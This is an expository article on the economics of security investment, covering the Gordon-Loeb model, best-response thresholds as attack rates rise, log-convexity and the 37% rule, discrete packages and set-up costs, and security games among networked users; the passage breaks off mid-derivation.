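# How much to invest in security at a given attack rate: thresholds, diminishing returns and the resulting infection probability

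## The decision: attacks, protection and expected loss

Security investment is the money that a person, firm or public body spends to make attacks on it less likely to succeed. Economists treat the decision of how much to spend as a trade-off between the certain cost of protection and the uncertain losses it prevents. Most of the models concern computer security, where an attack may be an infected email or an attempt to break into a customer database, but the same reasoning applies to burglar alarms and vaccination.

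Take a firm that expects r attacks in the coming year. This attack rate counts every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The firm spends an amount a on protection, its investment, and each attack then succeeds with probability p(a), the infection probability, which falls as a rises. A successful attack, or infection, costs the firm L on average, counting repairs, lost sales, legal fees and whatever else has a price. The engineer La (2017), in *Effects of Degree Correlations in Interdependent Security*, gives such a firm a total expected cost of

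C(a) = r·L·p(a) + a

Multiplying r by p(a) gives the expected number of infections, and multiplying that by L gives the expected loss in money. The last term is the cost of protection. Spending more on protection lowers the expected loss but raises this cost, so the firm chooses the a that minimizes the sum.

Suppose the firm expects ten attacks a year and each infection costs it $100,000. Without new protection, one attack in five succeeds, and each additional $40,000 of spending halves the infection probability.

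| Investment a | Infection probability p(a) | Expected infections r·p(a) | Expected loss r·L·p(a) | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 20% | 2 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $40,000 | 10% | 1 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| $80,000 | 5% | 0.5 | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| $120,000 | 2.5% | 0.25 | $25,000 | $145,000 |
| $160,000 | 1.25% | 0.125 | $12,500 | $172,500 |

A firm that must pick one of these rows spends $80,000 and still expects an infection every two years. Spending another $80,000 would reduce the infection probability to 1.25%, but would avoid only $37,500 of expected losses.

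### Marginal benefit, convexity and best response

The marginal benefit of protection is the expected loss that the next dollar of spending removes. In the table the first $40,000 removes $100,000 of expected loss, the next $40,000 removes $50,000, and the one after that only $25,000, which is less than it costs. If the firm can spend any amount it likes, it stops where the last dollar saves exactly one dollar:

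−r·L·p′(a) = 1

Here p′(a), the slope of the infection probability, is negative, so the left-hand side is the marginal benefit. For the firm in the table, solving the equation gives an optimal investment of about $72,000, with an infection probability of 5.8% and a total cost of about $129,000.

The stopping rule is safe because p(a) is convex, meaning that each extra dollar lowers the infection probability by less than the dollar before it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to one of the standard models, gives the usual argument for convexity, which is that a sensible buyer starts with the measures that reduce risk most per dollar. La assumes that p(a) is continuous, decreasing and strictly convex, and relies on a theorem by Baryshnikov, who showed that under certain technical conditions p(a) is also log-convex. This stronger property means that the logarithm of p(a)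 is convex too, so each extra dollar gives no larger a *percentage* cut than the one before. The table shows the limiting case, in which the percentage cut stays the same.

In practice, firms often have to buy protection in whole units, such as a firewall. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) acknowledge that firms often need discrete purchases to get any result, but argue that they can usually spread the spending over small increments and can partly reverse it by selling equipment or dismissing staff. That seems fair for a large firm adding to an existing security budget, but less convincing for a small one buying its first serious system.

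The firm's best response to an attack rate r, written I(r), is the investment that minimises C(a) at that rate. The term comes from game theory and fits because the firm takes r as given. In the example above, the best response to ten attacks a year is $72,000. At two attacks a year, even the first dollar of protection would save only about 69 cents, so the best response is to spend nothing. The infection probability after the best response is p*(r) = p(I(r)), and an optimally protected firm still expects r·p*(r) infections.

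### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The attack rate r is a count. It can be 0.3 or 3,000, and the firm does not choose it. Vulnerability, written v, is the infection probability before any new investment, so v = p(0), which is 20% in the table. The infection probability p(a) is what v becomes once the firm has spent a. Both v and p(a) describe a single attack. The probability of at least one infection describes the whole year, and if attacks succeed or fail independently of one another it equals

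1 − (1 − p(a))^r

Ten attacks, each with a 5% chance of success, give 0.5 expected infections. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one infection is about 40%. The expected number is higher because it counts every infection in years with two or more. With a single attack, both figures are 5%. With a hundred attacks, the firm expects five infections, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%, so further attacks can barely raise that chance.

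This matters when using survey data in a model. If 40% of firms report a breach in a given year, that share is neither p(a) nor r·p(a), and calculating either from it requires knowing how many attacks the firms faced.

The literature defines v inconsistently. Gordon and Loeb define it as the probability that an attack succeeds once launched. *Investing in Cybersecurity* presents the same model but defines v as the probability of a breach under current conditions, and attributes differences in v largely to the threats a firm anticipates. This second definition already includes the chance of being attacked, so multiplying a 20% score from *Investing in Cybersecurity* by an attack rate would count the attacks twice.

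Zero investment rarely means zero protection. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, state that a firm which invests nothing further keeps the protection already reflected in v. Other models set p(0) to 1 for convenience. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which treats the added cyber risk of firms that deploy AI systems, assigns a breach probability of 1 to a firm that spends nothing on AI-specific defence. The paper cautions that this represents full exposure to the added risk, not a certain breach of the whole firm.

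### What the cost function takes for granted

C(a) contains only averages, so it suits a risk-neutral firm, which is indifferent between two prospects with the same expected value. In Gordon and Loeb's example, such a firm values an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000 the same as an even chance of gaining $40,000 or $60,000. They think risk neutrality is a reasonable assumption for most security problems, but they exclude catastrophic losses, such as those that might follow an attack on national assets. They add in a footnote that a risk-averse firm would invest more, and that its investment would increase with its risk aversion.

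That footnote is too confident. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, a survey of fifty years of theory, reports that Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that greater risk aversion can also lead to less protection. In Peter's example, someone with wealth of 200 faces a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35%. Expected wealth is 135 either way, and the variance is also the same. But the worst outcome falls from 100 to 70, because someone who pays for protection may still suffer the loss. People who particularly dislike very bad outcomes will therefore refuse the offer. Jullien and colleagues later proved that more risk aversion raises spending only when the probability of loss is below a threshold, which depends on the preferences of the people compared. The risk-neutral answer is therefore a benchmark, and for a badly exposed firm nobody can say in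 general whether a cautious manager should spend more or less than that.

The product r·L·p(a) counts the full loss L for every infection, which makes losses additive. La defends this by noting that a user whose machine catches a second piece of malware must spend time and money again, and that a network operator has to assess the damage after every breach. In the opposite case, the loss saturates because the first infection does all the harm. As Gordon and Loeb put it, "once you're shot dead, additional threats are irrelevant". In their example, a firm with a vulnerability of 10% faces two independent threats with probabilities of 80% and 90%. Adding the risks gives 17%, but the chance of a loss is 16.28%, since the firm can lose only once. The choice between the two assumptions hardly matters at such low rates, but it matters a great deal at a hundred attacks a year.

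C(a) covers a single year, in which the firm spends and then the attacks arrive. Protection does not wear out, and the firm must commit its money before seeing how the year develops. Callegaro and colleagues object that a static model like this gives no guidance on *when* to invest. In their own model, protection depreciates and attacks come in bursts.

The remaining assumption is that the firm's spending does not affect the attack rate r. Gordon and Loeb justify it by arguing that firms usually have more influence over their vulnerability than over the threats they face, but they allow for exceptions. For example, if every employee with access to a file counts as a threat, the firm can lower the threat by restricting access. A more serious difficulty is that attackers may avoid well-protected targets. The best response I(r) is still useful in both cases because it describes what a firm would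 do at each attack rate, however that rate is determined.

### Where the problem comes from

The economists Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, separated two ways of dealing with a risk besides buying insurance. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller, as a backup copy does. Self-protection makes it less likely, as a lock does. In their model of self-protection, as Peter sets it out, a person with wealth w spends a and then loses L with probability p(a), for an expected utility of

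p(a)·u(w − a − L) + (1 − p(a))·u(w − a)

where u is the value the person places on final wealth. For a risk-neutral person u(w) is simply w, and the expression collapses to w − a − L·p(a). Maximising that is the same as minimising L·p(a) + a, which is the firm's cost function with exactly one attack.

Thirty years later, Gordon and Loeb applied the problem to computer security. In their model, a firm owns an "information set", such as a customer list, a strategic plan or a website, and must decide how much to add to its existing protection. They describe the set by the loss from a breach, the probability of a single threat, and the vulnerability. One of their symbols conflicts with the notation above, because their L is the loss already multiplied by the probability of an attack.

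| Quantity | Gordon and Loeb | Symbol here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of attacks | t, the probability of one attack | r, the expected number of attacks |
| Cost of one successful attack | λ | L |
| Expected loss if every attack succeeded | L = tλ | r·L |
| Infection probability before new spending | v | v = p(0) |
| New spending on protection | z | a |
| Infection probability after new spending | S(z, v) | p(a) |
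| Best amount to spend | z* | I(r) |

Gordon and Loeb maximise the net benefit of protection, which in the right-hand column's symbols is (v − p(a))·r·L − a. Since v·r·L does not depend on a, the same investment also minimises C(a). They require that an invulnerable information set stay invulnerable, that p(0) equal v, and that p(a) fall at a decreasing rate towards zero without ever reaching it. Even a tiny sum therefore buys some protection, which makes sense only if the firm already has security staff and systems to build on. For explicit answers they use two families of curves:

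p(a) = v/(αa + 1)^β  and  p(a) = v^(αa + 1)

where α > 0 and β ≥ 1 measure how productive the spending is. The second family is an exponential in disguise. It equals v·exp(−ξa) with ξ = α·ln(1/v), where ξ is the effectiveness of investment, the constant rate at which spending lowers the infection probability. For both families they prove the result that made the model famous, that the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect without it.

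Their threat probability t cannot exceed 1, so the original model covers at most one attack per period. Callegaro and colleagues extend it to many attacks by letting each one succeed or fail independently and summing the losses. If p(a) stays constant over the year, the expected total is again r·L·p(a).

Research on networks needed this extension because a firm's risk in a network depends on what other firms do. Kunreuther and Heal founded the field in 2003 with their interdependent security games. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) recounts their example of an airline that screens its own luggage but can still receive a dangerous bag from a carrier that does not, which wastes the first airline's spending on screening. La extends the idea to large populations of agents, whose attack rate r combines direct attacks with indirect ones from infected neighbours. Each agent observes its r and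 picks the investment that minimises C(a), within a range that may include a compulsory minimum. In a companion paper, *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017), La offers the simple model as a guide to the qualitative behaviour of agents and does not claim that its numbers will hold in practice.

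## The basic best response: nothing below a threshold, then slowly rising investment

In La's model, each agent spends at least a required minimum, I_min, which may be zero, and at most a budget limit, I_max. If protection has diminishing returns, the best response I(r) stays at the minimum while attacks are rare, then rises with r until it reaches the budget limit.

### Threshold, rise and cap

In La's model, an agent has exactly one best investment at each attack rate. Because p(a) is strictly convex and the cost of protection only adds a straight line, the total cost is also strictly convex for any r above zero. If two different investments tied for the lowest total cost, an investment halfway between them would cost less than either, so neither could be the cheapest.

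Now take an agent at I_min that is thinking of spending one more dollar. That dollar would save it r·L·|p′(I_min)|, where the bars remove the minus sign from the slope. If the saving is a dollar or less, the agent should stay where it is, because every later dollar would save even less. It therefore spends only the minimum at all attack rates up to

r_min = 1/(L·|p′(I_min)|)

This is the investment threshold. For the firm in the earlier table, it is about 2.9 attacks a year, which is why the firm spent nothing when it faced two attacks a year.

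Gordon and Loeb derived the same condition in 2002, but wrote it as a limit on the potential loss instead of the attack rate. The two versions are equivalent because r and L enter the cost only as a product, so halving the loss from each infection doubles the threshold attack rate. The condition also appears in models that differ more from this one. In *Pricing and Investments in Internet Security* (2011), where users can infect one another, a user invests nothing if the first dollar of protection reduces the joint risk by less than a dollar. Callegaro and colleagues let a firm invest continuously through the year, and it spends only when one more unit of protection is worth more than it costs.

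The threshold is above zero only if the first small investment has a limited effect per dollar. If p(a) were infinitely steep at a = 0, as v − c·√a is, the agent would buy some protection at any attack rate above zero. Gordon and Loeb exclude such curves by assuming that p(a) is smooth everywhere. La assumes smoothness only strictly between I_min and I_max, so La's model allows a threshold of zero.

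Above r_min the stopping rule r·L·|p′(a)| = 1 applies. Solving it for r gives the attack rate at which the agent would choose a particular investment a:

r = 1/(L·|p′(a)|)

As a grows, |p′(a)| shrinks, so larger investments need higher attack rates to justify them. I(r) therefore rises strictly with r until it reaches the whole budget, I_max, at r_max = 1/(L·|p′(I_max)|). Above r_max, the agent would spend more if the budget allowed it.

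To see how fast investment rises in between, differentiate the condition r·L·p′(I) = −1 with respect to r. This gives L·p′(I) + r·L·p″(I)·I′(r) = 0, and therefore

I′(r) = −p′(I)/(r·p″(I))

p″ measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish. When they diminish quickly, a small increase in investment is enough to bring the saving from the last dollar back down to a dollar, so the response to another attack is small. The r in the denominator also makes the response smaller at high attack rates, because one more attack is a large change for an agent that expects two but a negligible one for an agent that expects two hundred. Gordon and Loeb give an equivalent formula in a footnote, for changes in the potential loss. Both versions need p(a) to have a second derivative, but I(r) rises strictly even without one, because that result follows from the required attack rate alone.

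### More attacks never justify weaker protection

La derives the rise in investment from strict convexity and differentiability. The direction of the response needs neither. Let a₁ be a best investment at a low attack rate r₁, and a₂ a best investment at a higher rate r₂. Each must cost no more than the other at its own attack rate:

r₁·L·p(a₁) + a₁ ≤ r₁·L·p(a₂) + a₂

r₂·L·p(a₂) + a₂ ≤ r₂·L·p(a₁) + a₁

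Add the two lines. The sum a₁ + a₂ appears on both sides and cancels, and what remains rearranges to

(r₂ − r₁)·L·(p(a₂) − p(a₁)) ≤ 0

Since r₂ is larger than r₁, p(a₂) cannot be larger than p(a₁). The infection probability at the optimum, p*(r), therefore never rises with the attack rate. Because p(a) is decreasing, this also means that optimal investment never falls as the attack rate rises.

This argument does not depend on the shape of p(a) or the set of available investments, so it also covers a firm that must choose between three security packages. It does not determine how much investment rises. Such a firm may keep the same package over a wide range of attack rates and then switch suddenly.

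An appendix to *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) proves a general result that gives the strict version, again without convexity. Applied here, the argument is that the slope of the cost with respect to a, r·L·p′(a) + 1, must be zero at a best investment strictly inside the permitted range. If p′(a) is negative, the slope cannot be zero at the same a for two different attack rates, so the best investments must differ.

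Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, reaches the same conclusion using a theorem by Topkis on submodular functions. Here, a cost function is submodular if extra investment saves more when the potential loss is larger. Lelarge used this theorem because security technologies often come in discrete units, so derivatives can't be applied. The theorem can also cover risk-averse agents, but only if their cost function, which then depends on their utility, is submodular too.

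Discrete choices of this kind are becoming more common in policy. In *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, Kanai and Matsuura (2026) study a planned Japanese scheme that will rate companies' security from three to five stars. In their model, a firm chooses among a few ranks, and a higher rank also brings it more business. If that extra business did not depend on the attack rate, it would cancel in the proof just as the cost of protection does. But they also assume that a published rank deters attackers, so the firm's choice changes the attack rate r itself and the proof no longer applies.

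The proof requires additive losses. The saving from stronger protection is then proportional to r, so a given improvement is worth ten times as much at a hundred attacks as at ten. If losses saturate, more attacks can reduce that saving, and a firm under heavier attack may spend less.

Investment rises with the attack rate, but it does not always rise with vulnerability. For it to do so, Lelarge requires that an extra dollar lower the infection probability at least as much for a more vulnerable agent as for a less vulnerable one. Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves, v^(αa + 1), violates this condition when the vulnerability v is close to 1. In one of their examples, the potential loss is $400,000 and α is 0.00001, and the firm invests only if its vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%. They illustrate the upper limit with a firm that is trying to sell one of its business units.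 So many people may already know of the plan that monitoring employees would hardly reduce the chance of a leak. The firm has good reason to leave the secret unprotected because protection works badly, and a higher attack rate would weaken that reason.

### The exponential case

La's worked example uses the exponential curve p(a) = exp(−ξa), with effectiveness ξ, so every attack succeeds against an agent that spends nothing. The stopping rule becomes r·L·ξ·exp(−ξa) = 1, and taking logarithms gives

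I(r) = ln(r·L·ξ)/ξ

whenever this lies between I_min and I_max. Below that range the agent spends I_min, and above it I_max. The two attack rates at which the formula starts and stops applying are

r_min = exp(ξ·I_min)/(L·ξ)  and  r_max = exp(ξ·I_max)/(L·ξ)

Suppose a small firm loses $50,000 per infection and can spend up to $80,000 a year on security. Its effectiveness ξ is 0.1 per $1,000, so each extra $1,000 reduces the infection probability by about 9.5%, and each extra $6,900 halves it. With the loss L in thousands of dollars, L·ξ is 50 × 0.1 = 5. The threshold is therefore 1/5, or 0.2 attacks a year, and the firm reaches its budget limit at e⁸/5, or about 596 attacks a year.

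| Attacks per year, r | Best investment I(r) | Slope I′(r), per additional attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $9,200 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $16,100 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $39,100 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $62,100 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $80,000 (limit) | $0 |

A firm that expects one attack every five years, right at the threshold, has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. It still does best to spend nothing, even though any attack will then succeed. The first $1,000 of protection would prevent only about $950 of expected loss, and the next $1,000 even less.

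Above the threshold, investment rises with the logarithm of the attack rate. Every tenfold rise in attacks adds about $23,000, whether the firm goes from one attack to ten or from ten to a hundred. Every doubling adds about $6,900, which is just enough to halve the infection probability. The slope is 1/(ξr), or $10,000 divided by the number of attacks, so at a hundred attacks a year, one more attack raises investment by only about $100.

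A compulsory minimum affects only firms that face few attacks. If a regulator required this firm to spend at least $20,000, the threshold would rise to e²/5, or about 1.5 attacks a year. Below that rate the firm would spend exactly $20,000. Above it, the rule would change nothing, since the firm would spend more anyway.

More effective protection lowers the threshold, so firms that used to spend nothing may start to invest, but it also lets a firm that already spends a lot get the same protection for less. If ξ doubled to 0.2, the example firm's threshold would fall to 0.1 attacks a year, while its best investment at ten attacks a year would drop from $39,100 to $23,000. Spending rises with effectiveness until r·L·ξ reaches e, about 2.7, and then falls.

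### When protection weakens as spending grows

The logarithm comes from the assumption that each dollar gives the same percentage cut as the one before, however much the firm has already spent. Gordon and Loeb's first family, p(a) = v/(αa + 1)^β, is less optimistic. Its first dollars give the largest percentage cuts, and later ones give smaller and smaller ones. The best response, written for r attacks, is

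I(r) = [(v·α·β·r·L)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

with a threshold at r = 1/(v·α·β·L). At high attack rates, investment grows roughly as r to the power 1/(β+1). Since β is at least 1, that is at most the square root of r.

For a fair comparison of the two families, the example firm's curves all start at the same infection probability, 100%, and with the same slope, so v = 1 and α·β = 0.1 per $1,000. They then share a threshold of 0.2 attacks a year. The table leaves out the budget limit.

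| Attacks per year | First family, β = 1 | First family, β = 2 | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $12,400 | $14,200 | $16,100 |
| 10 | $60,700 | $53,700 | $39,100 |
| 100 | $213,600 | $138,700 | $62,100 |

The three optimal investments are within $4,000 of each other at one attack a year, but at a hundred the largest is more than three times the smallest. With β = 1, spending $80,000 still leaves an infection probability of 11%, compared with about one in 3,000 on the exponential curve. At high attack rates, the expected losses from that 11% justify much more spending, and the firm reaches its $80,000 limit at 16 attacks a year instead of 596. As β grows with α·β held fixed, the first family approaches the exponential, and the optimal investment's growth with r changes from a power of r towards a logarithm.

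Measurements from firms that see only one or two attacks a year would therefore be of little use in deciding what a heavily attacked firm should spend. The curve has to be chosen on other grounds, and so far there is little empirical evidence to go on. Callegaro and colleagues use the first family with β = 1, α = 0.1 per $1,000 and a vulnerability of 65%, values that match an earlier calibration to synthetic data. They assume an average loss of $10,000 per breach and, because they had no reliable estimates for a single organisation, about 60 attacks a year, which they note fits a 2024 survey by the insurer Hiscox. With these values, the static formula above gives a threshold of about 1.5 attacks a year and a best investment of about $52,000. Doubling the attacks to 120 raises the best investment by roughly half, to about $78,000. Their own model also includes depreciation and a penalty for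 spending too fast, so its optimal investments are not exactly these sums.

### Diminishing returns and diminishing response

In both families, each additional attack raises investment by less than the one before. This diminishing response is a property of I(r) and differs from diminishing returns, which are the convexity of p(a). Diminishing returns are enough to ensure a single best investment that rises with r, but they do not guarantee that the rise slows down.

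Suppose the example firm, with the same loss of $50,000, has a different protection curve:

p(a) = 1 − 0.1·√(1 + a)

where a is in thousands of dollars and runs from 0 to 80. The infection probability falls from 90% to 10% over this range. Returns clearly diminish, since the first ten-point reduction costs $3,000, the second $5,000 and the third $7,000. Yet the best response works out at 6.25r² − 1, again in thousands of dollars, for attack rates between 0.4 and 3.6. The firm spends $5,250 at one attack a year, $24,000 at two and $55,250 at three. Its spending accelerates.

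The required attack rate, 1/(L·|p′(a)|), explains the difference. I(r) rises at a decreasing rate if this required rate climbs ever more steeply with a, that is, if 1/|p′(a)| is strictly convex. For the exponential curve it grows like exp(ξa), and for Gordon and Loeb's first family like (αa + 1)^(β+1), so both meet the condition. For the square-root curve it grows only like √(1 + a), which climbs less and less steeply, so a small increase in attacks is enough to justify a large block of further spending. The condition involves p‴, the rate at which p″ changes, and the usual assumption of diminishing returns does not restrict p‴.

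Spending cannot accelerate forever, however, because p(a) cannot fall below zero. Suppose the budget is unlimited and p(a) is convex. Between a/2 and a, the infection probability falls by at least (a/2)·|p′(a)|. As a grows, p(a) approaches a limit and these falls shrink to zero, so a·|p′(a)| must also tend to zero. At the best response, a = I(r) and |p′(a)| = 1/(r·L), so investment per attack, I(r)/r, tends to zero as r grows, even if spending accelerates at first.

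Log-convexity gives a more useful limit, and one that holds at every attack rate. It requires p·p″ to be at least as large as (p′)². Putting this into the formula for the slope of I(r), and using |p′| = 1/(r·L) at the optimum, gives

I′(r) ≤ L·p*(r)

One more attack a year therefore raises investment by no more than the expected loss from that attack. At ten attacks a year, the example firm on the exponential curve has an infection probability of 2%, so the limit is 2% of $50,000, or $1,000. The slope in the table equals this limit because the exponential is the borderline case of log-convexity. Since p*(r) never rises with r, neither does the limit. The square-root curve is log-convex up to $24,000, and in that range the firm's spending accelerates but stays within the limit.

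Log-convexity also limits total spending. Lelarge used it to extend Gordon and Loeb's 37% rule from their two families to every decreasing log-convex curve. At the best investment I, the logarithm of p has slope −1/(r·L·p(I)). A convex function never falls below its tangent lines, so extending this tangent back to zero investment gives v ≥ p(I)·exp(z), where z = I/(r·L·p(I)). It follows that I = z·r·L·p(I) ≤ r·L·v·z·exp(−z). Since z·exp(−z) is at most 1/e, I is at most about 37% of r·L·v, the expected loss without investment. On the exponential curve, the example firm reaches this maximum at about 0.54 attacks a year, when it spends $10,000 against an expected loss of $27,200. At ten attacks a year, it spends less than 8% of the loss it would expect without investing.

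These limits are guaranteed only if real protection is log-convex. Lelarge gives a reason why it might be. Suppose a firm can choose from a list of measures that work independently, each of which multiplies the infection probability by some factor. The logarithms of these factors add up. A firm that can buy fractions of measures will start with those that reduce the logarithm most per dollar, so each further dollar reduces it by no more than the last, which makes protection log-convex. Fractional purchases are a mild simplification for a firm with a large budget. Independence is harder to accept, because two antivirus programs that rely on similar lists of known malware will tend to miss the same attacks. The second program then cuts the infection probability by a smaller percentage than it would alone, but this by itself doesn't undermine log-convexity. Log-convexity can fail when measures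 work better together, such as an alarm system and the staff to answer it. If the firm gets little from the first purchase until it has made the second, the percentage cuts can grow with spending, and neither limit is guaranteed.

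## When investment jumps, and when agents give up

A firm that has neither an alarm system nor the staff to answer it gets almost nothing for its first dollar of protection. Such a firm would never invest under the test used so far, which is whether the first dollar saves more than a dollar. It has to compare the total cost of each possible investment with the total losses that investment would prevent.

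Spending a is better than spending nothing if r·L·p(a) + a is less than r·L·p(0). For that, r must exceed a/(L·[p(0) − p(a)]). Every possible investment has a break-even attack rate of this kind, and the agent starts to invest at the lowest of them:

r_min = min over a > 0 of a / (L·[p(0) − p(a)])

The investment that sets this threshold is the one that reduces the infection probability most per dollar, compared with investing nothing. If returns diminish from the first dollar, smaller investments always reduce it more per dollar, so the break-even rate falls towards the earlier threshold, 1/(L·|p′(0)|), as a shrinks. Spending then grows smoothly from zero. If a large investment reduces the probability most per dollar, spending jumps from zero to that amount.

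### Products and set-up costs

Suppose a firm can buy a security product for $20,000 a year that cuts the chance that an attack causes an infection from 50% to 10%, and each infection costs $50,000. The product prevents 0.4 infections per attack on average, which saves $20,000, so the firm should buy it if it expects more than one attack a year. If the firm follows this rule, the share of attacks that succeed drops from 50% to 10% as the expected rate passes one a year. Lelarge applies the same rule, for a single attack, to computer users who either protect themselves or don't.

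Now let the vendor add a cheaper package and a more expensive one.

| Package | Yearly cost | Infection probability | Best choice at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 50% | Fewer than 1 attack a year |
| Basic | $15,000 | 30% | No attack rate |
| Standard | $20,000 | 10% | 1 to 7.5 attacks a year |
| Premium | $50,000 | 2% | More than 7.5 attacks a year |

The firm never chooses the basic package, which would pay for itself above 1.5 attacks a year, because the standard package is already the better buy at that rate. The premium package costs $30,000 more than the standard one and prevents only $4,000 more in losses per attack, so the firm upgrades only above 7.5 attacks a year.

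A set-up cost makes investment jump even if protection improves smoothly afterwards. The earlier example firm with the exponential curve loses $50,000 per infection and has an effectiveness of 0.1 per $1,000. If it must first pay $10,000 for a monitoring system that stops nothing by itself, its threshold rises from 0.2 attacks a year to about 0.63. At that threshold, its spending jumps from zero to $21,500, including the set-up cost. Gordon and Loeb note in a footnote that fixed costs widen the range in which investment does not pay and raise the share of the expected loss that a firm should spend once it does invest. At its new threshold, the example firm spends 68% of the loss it would expect without protection, far above their 37% limit.

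### Straight-line and S-shaped protection

If every dollar removes the same number of percentage points, p(a) is a straight line, and so is the total cost. A straight line has its lowest point at one end, so the firm buys all the protection it can or none. For example, suppose $50,000 eliminates an infection probability of 50%, so each percentage point costs $1,000 to remove. With a loss of $50,000 per infection, removing a point saves $500 per attack. The firm spends nothing below two attacks a year and the full $50,000 above. Increasing returns also lead to all or nothing, because the total cost curve then lies above the straight line between its ends.

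At two attacks a year this firm expects to lose $50,000 without protection, so at the threshold it is willing to spend its entire expected loss. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found that firms may come close to this even when returns diminish. The curves in question are

p(a) = v·(1 − a/b)^k

for investments up to b, where the infection probability reaches zero. Willemson argues that enough money does remove some threats completely. For any k above 1 returns diminish and spending rises without a jump, but if k is close to 1 it rises very fast. With k = 1.1 and the other numbers as before, the best investment is zero up to 1.8 attacks a year, $30,700 at two and $47,900 at 2.5. Nobody looking at a firm's annual budgets could tell this from a jump.

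Such a firm should spend at most ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of its expected loss. This maximum is 50% for k = 2 and 79% for k = 1.1, and it approaches 100% as k approaches 1. For large k it falls towards Gordon and Loeb's 37%. The curves break the 37% rule because they are not log-convex, which means each extra dollar gives a larger percentage cut than the one before. The rule can fail even for curves that never reach zero, as Gordon and Loeb required. In the critical case the best investment is b/k, which is less than b, so Willemson could replace the end of the curve with a tail that never reaches zero and leave the best investment unchanged. This gave a counterexample that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, with a best investment of up to 50% of the expected loss. To get close to 100%, Willemson dropped their requirement that the second derivative be continuous.

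Kjell Hausken of the University of Stavanger had broken the rule first, as Willemson recounts, but with curves that depart further from Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. Hausken's alternatives include another curve with diminishing returns, a straight line, a curve with increasing returns and an S-shaped curve. On the S-shaped curve the first dollars achieve little, the next ones achieve a lot, and only then do returns diminish. The alarm and its staff are a case of this kind. A simple example is

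p(a) = exp(−(a/20)²)

with a in thousands of dollars. The first $5,000 lowers the infection probability by only six percentage points, while $20,000 lowers it by 63. If each infection costs $50,000, the best responses are as follows.

| Attacks per year | Best investment | Infection probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.63 | $0 | 100% |
| Just above 0.63 | $22,400 | 28% |
| 1 | $27,900 | 14% |
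| 2 | $33,600 | 6% |
| 10 | $43,300 | 0.9% |

No attack rate justifies an investment between zero and $22,400. After the jump, spending rises slowly, much as it does with diminishing returns throughout.

The usual rule of spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar can mislead here. At the threshold, two spending levels satisfy it, $7,300 and $22,400. Total cost reaches a local peak of $34,700 at the smaller one, compared with $31,300 for spending either nothing or $22,400. A firm that buys protection in small steps, and stops as soon as a step fails to pay for itself, would never reach $22,400 and would conclude from its own experience that security spending does not work.

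### Protecting, self-insuring or doing nothing

Straight-line costs and benefits also underlie the security games of Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*. Each of N computer users faces one possible attack, which comes with probability r. Users can buy protection, such as a firewall, and self-insurance, such as backups. Full protection costs b, full self-insurance costs c, and half of either costs half as much. A user who chooses protection e and self-insurance s, both between 0 and 1, has an expected cost of

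r·L·(1 − s)·(1 − H) + b·e + c·s

where H is the level of protection that results from everyone's choices. For a user alone, H is simply e.

This cost is linear in e for a given s, and linear in s for a given e. A lone user therefore protects fully, self-insures fully or does nothing. Buying both is wasteful because either one removes the whole expected loss. The user starts to act when r·L exceeds the smaller of b and c. If backups are cheaper than protection, the user never buys protection. Spending still jumps when the attack rate passes the threshold, but every attack succeeds and the user restores the files afterwards. A jump in security spending therefore doesn't prove that the infection probability has fallen.

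With more users, the outcome depends on how their efforts combine. Grossklags and colleagues derive the following conditions for outcomes in which no user gains by changing only their own choice. In the weakest-link row, e₀ is the lowest level of protection that any user starts with.

| Game | H is the | All protect | All self-insure | All do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort | average protection | r·L > bN and c > b + r·L·(N − 1)/N | r·L > bN but c is lower than that, or c < r·L < bN | r·L < bN and r·L < c |
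| Weakest link | lowest protection | r·L > b, and either c ≥ r·L or e₀ > (r·L − c)/(r·L − b) | r·L > c, and either b > r·L or e₀ is lower than that | r·L < b and r·L < c |
| Best shot | highest protection | Never | c < b and c < r·L | r·L < b and r·L < c |

Suppose an attack costs $1,000, full protection $20 and full self-insurance $50. A lone user buys protection once the probability of an attack exceeds 2%. In a total-effort group of ten, each user gets only a tenth of the benefit of their own protection, so the probability must exceed 20% before protection can make sense. In a group of a hundred, it would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible. Self-insurance benefits only its buyer, and its threshold is 5% in a group of any size.

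The weakest-link game is an exception to the all-or-nothing pattern. Nobody gains by having more protection than the least protected user, so everyone can settle on the same intermediate level. This outcome is fragile. With the same costs and an attack probability of 50%, users are better off with backups unless the least protected user has at least 94% of full protection. In a large group, a rumour that one member might stop protecting is enough to make everyone switch to backups. The best-shot game has no stable protection, because once one user is secure the others stop protecting themselves, and if nobody is secure someone has a reason to start.

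*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models users with different attack probabilities, losses and costs. As attacks become more common, these users reach their thresholds at different times. Total spending in a large population can rise smoothly even if no user ever buys partial protection, so smooth industry-wide spending does not rule out jumps at individual firms.

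### Giving up when the first infection does all the damage

Jumps upward fit the earlier result that more attacks never justify weaker protection. That result assumed additive losses. If losses saturate, the firm loses L once or not at all, and its expected cost is

C(a) = L·(1 − exp(−r·p(a))) + a

The expression in brackets is the chance of at least one infection when attacks arrive independently at random, at an average of r a year. The stopping rule becomes

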